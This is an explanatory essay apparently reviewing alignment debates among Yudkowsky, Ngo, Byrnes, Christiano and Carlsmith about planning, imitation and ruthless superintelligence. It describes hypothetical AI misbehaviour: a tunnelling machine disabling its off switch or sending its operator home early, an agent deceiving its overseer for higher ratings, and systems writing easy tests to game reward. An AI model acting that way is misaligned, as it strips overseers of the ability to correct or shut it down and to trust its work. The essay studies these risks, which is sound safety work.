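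*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, reconstructs a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth about plans in general. Wentworth imagines a list of every plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. He argues that most of the top-ranked plans involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because a plan has to contain a great deal of information to respect everything people value. Someone who asks a machine for a plan that works will therefore probably get a harmful one, even if the machine only writes the plan and doesn't carry it out.

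A comment that appears to be Ngo's tests the argument that a machine can't safely be asked to cure cancer by substituting other tasks. The conclusion is false for winning at chess and probably false for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, though he would accept it for taking over the galaxy. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than winning at chess. One reader proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level, and another reader admitted that nobody knows the threshold.

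### What AI mathematics has settled

AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. When FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, came out in 2024, models solved less than 2 per cent of it. Their scores have risen greatly since. Some AI results have come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

A machine that did original mathematics but couldn't take over the world would fit Ngo's view, but Yudkowsky also allowed for such a machine, so building one wouldn't settle their disagreement. It would be evidence against the view that research-level mathematics requires a machine as dangerous as the ones Yudkowsky fears.

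This kind of progress also doesn't settle whether skill at mathematics brings agency with it. Ngo meant a system that understood only mathematics, or perhaps some other sciences as well. Developers train general language models on much else, so a model that was good at both mathematics and planning might have learned each separately. A better test would be to train one system on mathematics alone and see whether it learned to plan in other domains faster than a similar system trained on something else. Finished proofs also don't show how the model found them, just as a strong chess move doesn't show whether it came from a search.

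### Imitation or consequences

Byrnes, who had proposed reserving "consequentialist" for preferences about the future, gives a different argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026). Suppose a machine founds an innovative company, hires its staff and keeps it growing for years. Random actions would practically never achieve that, so something must explain how the machine finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The machine may want certain things to happen and search for actions that lead to them, which he calls consequentialism. Or it may have learned to predict what a skilled person would do, and do the same.

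He believes language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, because they first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. In his view this is also why they aren't ruthless, since most of the people they imitate aren't. But he thinks imitation can't take a machine far beyond what people already know.

To show why, Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. In a comparable situation, people with roughly the same brains as in 30,000 BC invented writing, science and industry without training data from outside. He thinks today's language models would fail to do the same. If they kept whatever ideas seemed right, they would train on their own mistakes, and the errors would multiply. To avoid this, they would need to test ideas against some objective, and after enough centuries this objective would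 outweigh everything they had learned from people.

He concludes that superintelligence will come either from a new kind of AI or from language models changed to draw fully on consequentialism. He expects the first, but thinks either would be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes counts both planning and reinforcement learning as consequentialism. A system trained by reinforcement learning may simply repeat what worked, as the Pong players did. Even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that open-ended discovery requires selection by results, which evolution also provides without forecasts. Whether planning is needed too depends on how much damage failures do. A machine that could learn to run companies only by bankrupting thousands of them would be far less useful than one that could foresee most of the bankruptcies.

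### Whether there are only two routes

When a reader asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He added that if another plausible approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is weak evidence, because a survey of known methods can't rule out unknown ones. Yudkowsky says that Hanson's view in 2008 didn't allow for anything like GPT-3.

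Readers suggested several other routes, including having a model think for a long time, keep its best work and train on that. Byrnes thinks this would fail in the sealed world because mistakes would get into the training material. Another suggestion was to surround language models with ordinary programs that organise their work and store their notes. He answered by imagining people living a century before linear algebra, who each work on the subject for an hour and then leave notes for the next person. He thinks they would never invent it, however good the notes, because absorbing the concepts well enough to build on them takes longer than an hour. He expects language models to have the same trouble with a new science that exists only in their notes.

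A more serious objection is that people invent things, so a good enough imitation of people would invent things too. Byrnes replied with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe before and after that month, but can't imitate Joe's learning process well enough to master a subject that nobody has written about. The reader pointed out that this is a shortcoming of today's models and doesn't show that imitation itself has a limit.

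The objection also shows that both explanations can be true of one machine, since imitation is a way of acquiring abilities and planning is a way of choosing actions. A machine that imitated planners closely enough might learn to plan and pick up their scruples. One reader therefore thought it more likely than not that developers could give a capable AI a decent character and keep training that character as the machine learned. Byrnes doubts that the decency would survive. He thinks learning that continues without human input needs an objective to keep it on course, and that the machine would end up maximising that objective.

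Reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training language models. Developers have a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then reinforce whatever led to correct answers. A reader argued that this should make Byrnes less confident that abilities come mostly from imitation. Byrnes cited several 2025 papers that play down the role of reinforcement, but the reader doubted that such findings would stay relevant for long. Byrnes also distinguished the computing power spent on reinforcement from its effect. If a model already solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement may only make that solution more common.

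He named three findings that would confuse him, to different degrees. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from scratch by reinforcement learning alone and the model was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. And he might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the original model would reach with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, too low for repeated sampling to find them. To his credit, he said this in advance, although he added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind.

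If a language model finds a correct new proof in mathematics, it has gone beyond the human record, and imitation plus some reinforcement can achieve more than a strict reading of Byrnes's argument suggests. But a computer can check a formal proof, so mathematics has the kind of reliable test that he says discovery requires. His sealed world is a much harder case, because models there would have to build whole new fields on other new fields without human help.

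### Why planning worries these authors

Arbital traces several dangers to planning. The first is that a planner can find a solution its designers never thought of. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that has the goal of making people happy and finds that it could forcibly drug them. The machine has not malfunctioned, since drugging people does score high on the ranking it was given.

Machines may also pursue subgoals that nobody gave them, because those subgoals help with almost any goal. Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 10 to finishing a tunnel and 0 to everything else, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it can disable the switch without risk, its expected utility is 10, so it does, even if it has no fear of being switched off. If tampering had a 20 per cent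 chance of ruining the project, the expected utility of tampering would be only 8, and the machine would leave the switch alone.

Forbidding the machine to touch the switch may not help much, because a planner that can't take the best route takes the next best, which is often very similar. For example, the machine might send the operator home early so that no one is there to use the switch. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

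All this requires the machine to understand switches and operators, which a chess program does not. Byrnes does not object to ruthless planners playing chess or designing chips.

### Attempts to leave the planning out

Because these dangers come from planning, some researchers have tried to build useful machines that do less of it. One proposal is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. But according to Arbital, many people who propose oracles want to ask them for plans that humans would then carry out. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said it makes no obvious difference to safety whether a machine sends a dangerous DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

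Ngo suggested a more limited planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could ensure that training produced it, but he pointed out that someone could make it dangerous just by describing the real world to it as its hypothetical problem. He seems right about what the planner would be able to do. The restriction still has some value because people can read a plan and refuse to follow it, though how much this protects them depends on whether they can recognise a bad plan.

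A machine that imitates people avoids choosing by outcome only if the people it imitates do too. To copy someone planning a bridge, the machine must either work out what would make the bridge stand up or reuse answers that people worked out earlier. If it reuses their answers, it will struggle with a bridge unlike any they built.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. The agent doesn't need its own preferences about outcomes, because the overseer considers outcomes when rating the action. It would also gain nothing by manipulating the overseer, since it follows the rating he would give on reflection, regardless of what he actually says.

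The difficulty is getting a machine to aim at that rating. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to object to a similar idea on the grounds that a system selected for getting people to press "approve" is still steering towards an outcome, the press of the button. If developers train the agent on real ratings, it may learn to pursue them, and deceiving the overseer would then help it get higher ones.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. When a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program, ordinary reinforcement learning can reward both steps if the program passes, so the system may learn to write easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing only by how good an overseer judges the tests to be, taking into account how useful they will be later. The system then has no incentive to set up a trick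 in one step that earns reward in a later one.

MONA and Christiano's proposal both move the long-range forecasting to the overseer. The advantage is that his ranking of outcomes guides the plan, so the machine doesn't need a ranking of its own. But this also limits the machine's usefulness. If it thinks of a brilliant first step whose point the overseer can't see, he will rate the step badly and the machine will learn not to take it. Arbital warns that attempts to remove planning may run into this kind of trade-off between safety and usefulness, though it doesn't conclude that they must all fail.

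### People who plan without being ruthless

Several of Byrnes's readers objected that people plan well enough to build civilisations, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and thinks this suggests that a capable machine could probably be made decent too. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he had already offered an explanation of how people can plan well without being ruthless.

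Byrnes proposes that the human brain has an "approval reward". When a man's friend seems pleased with him, his brain rewards him, and when she seems displeased, it punishes him. This also happens when he only imagines what she would think, so he can feel proud of keeping a promise that nobody knows about. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she sees it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want her to see it doing so, which gives it no reason to behave when she isn't looking. The approval reward differs because it responds to the man's thoughts and plans, which his brain can detect even when his friends can't.

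Byrnes also uses this to explain long-term planning. An 18-year-old decides to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. At a discount of just 1 per cent a day, a reward 15 years away would keep about a trillionth of a trillionth of its value (0.99⁵⁴⁷⁵). The student has also never been a doctor, so she can't be repeating something that was rewarded before. Byrnes thinks she takes the class because working towards medicine makes her proud now. Similarly, someone saving for a car enjoys telling friends about the plan, or imagining telling them.

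The student is still planning. She chose chemistry because she forecast that it would help her become a doctor, and she would presumably drop it if she learned that medical schools no longer cared about it. The approval reward explains why the plan appeals to her today.

Byrnes supports the theory with the example of people who take highly paid jobs to give the money away. Outsiders tend to assume that these people really want the money, and he says the practice became more common once there was a community that admired it. This fits his theory, but a community also spreads the idea and attracts people who already wanted to do it. The brain circuit he proposes is a hypothesis, and he says nobody has worked out the details.

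If Byrnes is right, it matters a great deal whether future machines have something similar. Language models show some signs of it, presumably picked up from people, but he says he doesn't know whether these would last in more powerful versions. He expects an agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning to lack it unless programmers write it into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do.

One of Byrnes's readers was more hopeful, arguing that people became trustworthy because others were good at spotting those who weren't, and that developers can examine a machine far more closely than people can examine each other. Byrnes replied that evolution selected the human reward system itself, whereas programmers write a machine's reward and training leaves it unchanged. He also thinks a clever enough machine could work out what its examiners were looking for and show them that. His reply is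 stronger against tests of behaviour than against methods that could read a machine's motives directly, if anyone develops reliable ones.

### Motives about actions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe machine needs good long-term goals. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI will end up with strange goals and pursue them at humanity's expense. Carlsmith accepts that present methods can't produce a machine that people would be happy to see pursue its goals without limit. But he thinks developers should aim for machines that follow instructions safely, and that this aim leaves more room for error.

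Such a machine would need motives that apply to actions. Before acting, it would check whether the action involves lying, and refuse if it does. It would refuse to lie now even if this meant telling five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. Carlsmith wants machines to treat instructions the same way. A machine told to shut down would do so, even though it could then follow no more instructions.

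The machine can still plan. If told to make a company profitable over five years, it would forecast, search and compare to do so, but it would care about the profits only because following the instruction involves them. Carlsmith also doubts there is much commercial demand for a machine that tries to control the entire future, since customers mostly want results within years.

Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will come to maximise a consistent utility function, because otherwise they would waste resources. Carlsmith replies that a machine that refuses to lie can have consistent preferences at any moment, even if they change from one moment to the next. Any losses from these changes may also be small. He notes that people who want to succeed often gain more from exercise or a public speaking class than from making their preferences more consistent.

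He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that a machine could seize power at almost no risk, so that even a slight wish for power would be enough to make it try. A machine with weaker options has to weigh what it would gain against its aversion to the methods and the danger of failing. If the tunnelling machine's aversion to disabling its switch counts as −5, disabling the switch scores 10 − 5 = 5 and leaving it alone scores 9.

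Carlsmith concedes that this may not protect the operator whom the machine could send home early. The machine's goal of finishing the tunnel still gives it a reason to look for a method that its aversion doesn't cover, and having more methods makes it more likely to find one. He therefore wants developers to restrict machines' abilities as well as their goals. He is more hopeful about machines of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research, but says relying on machines smarter than people to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.
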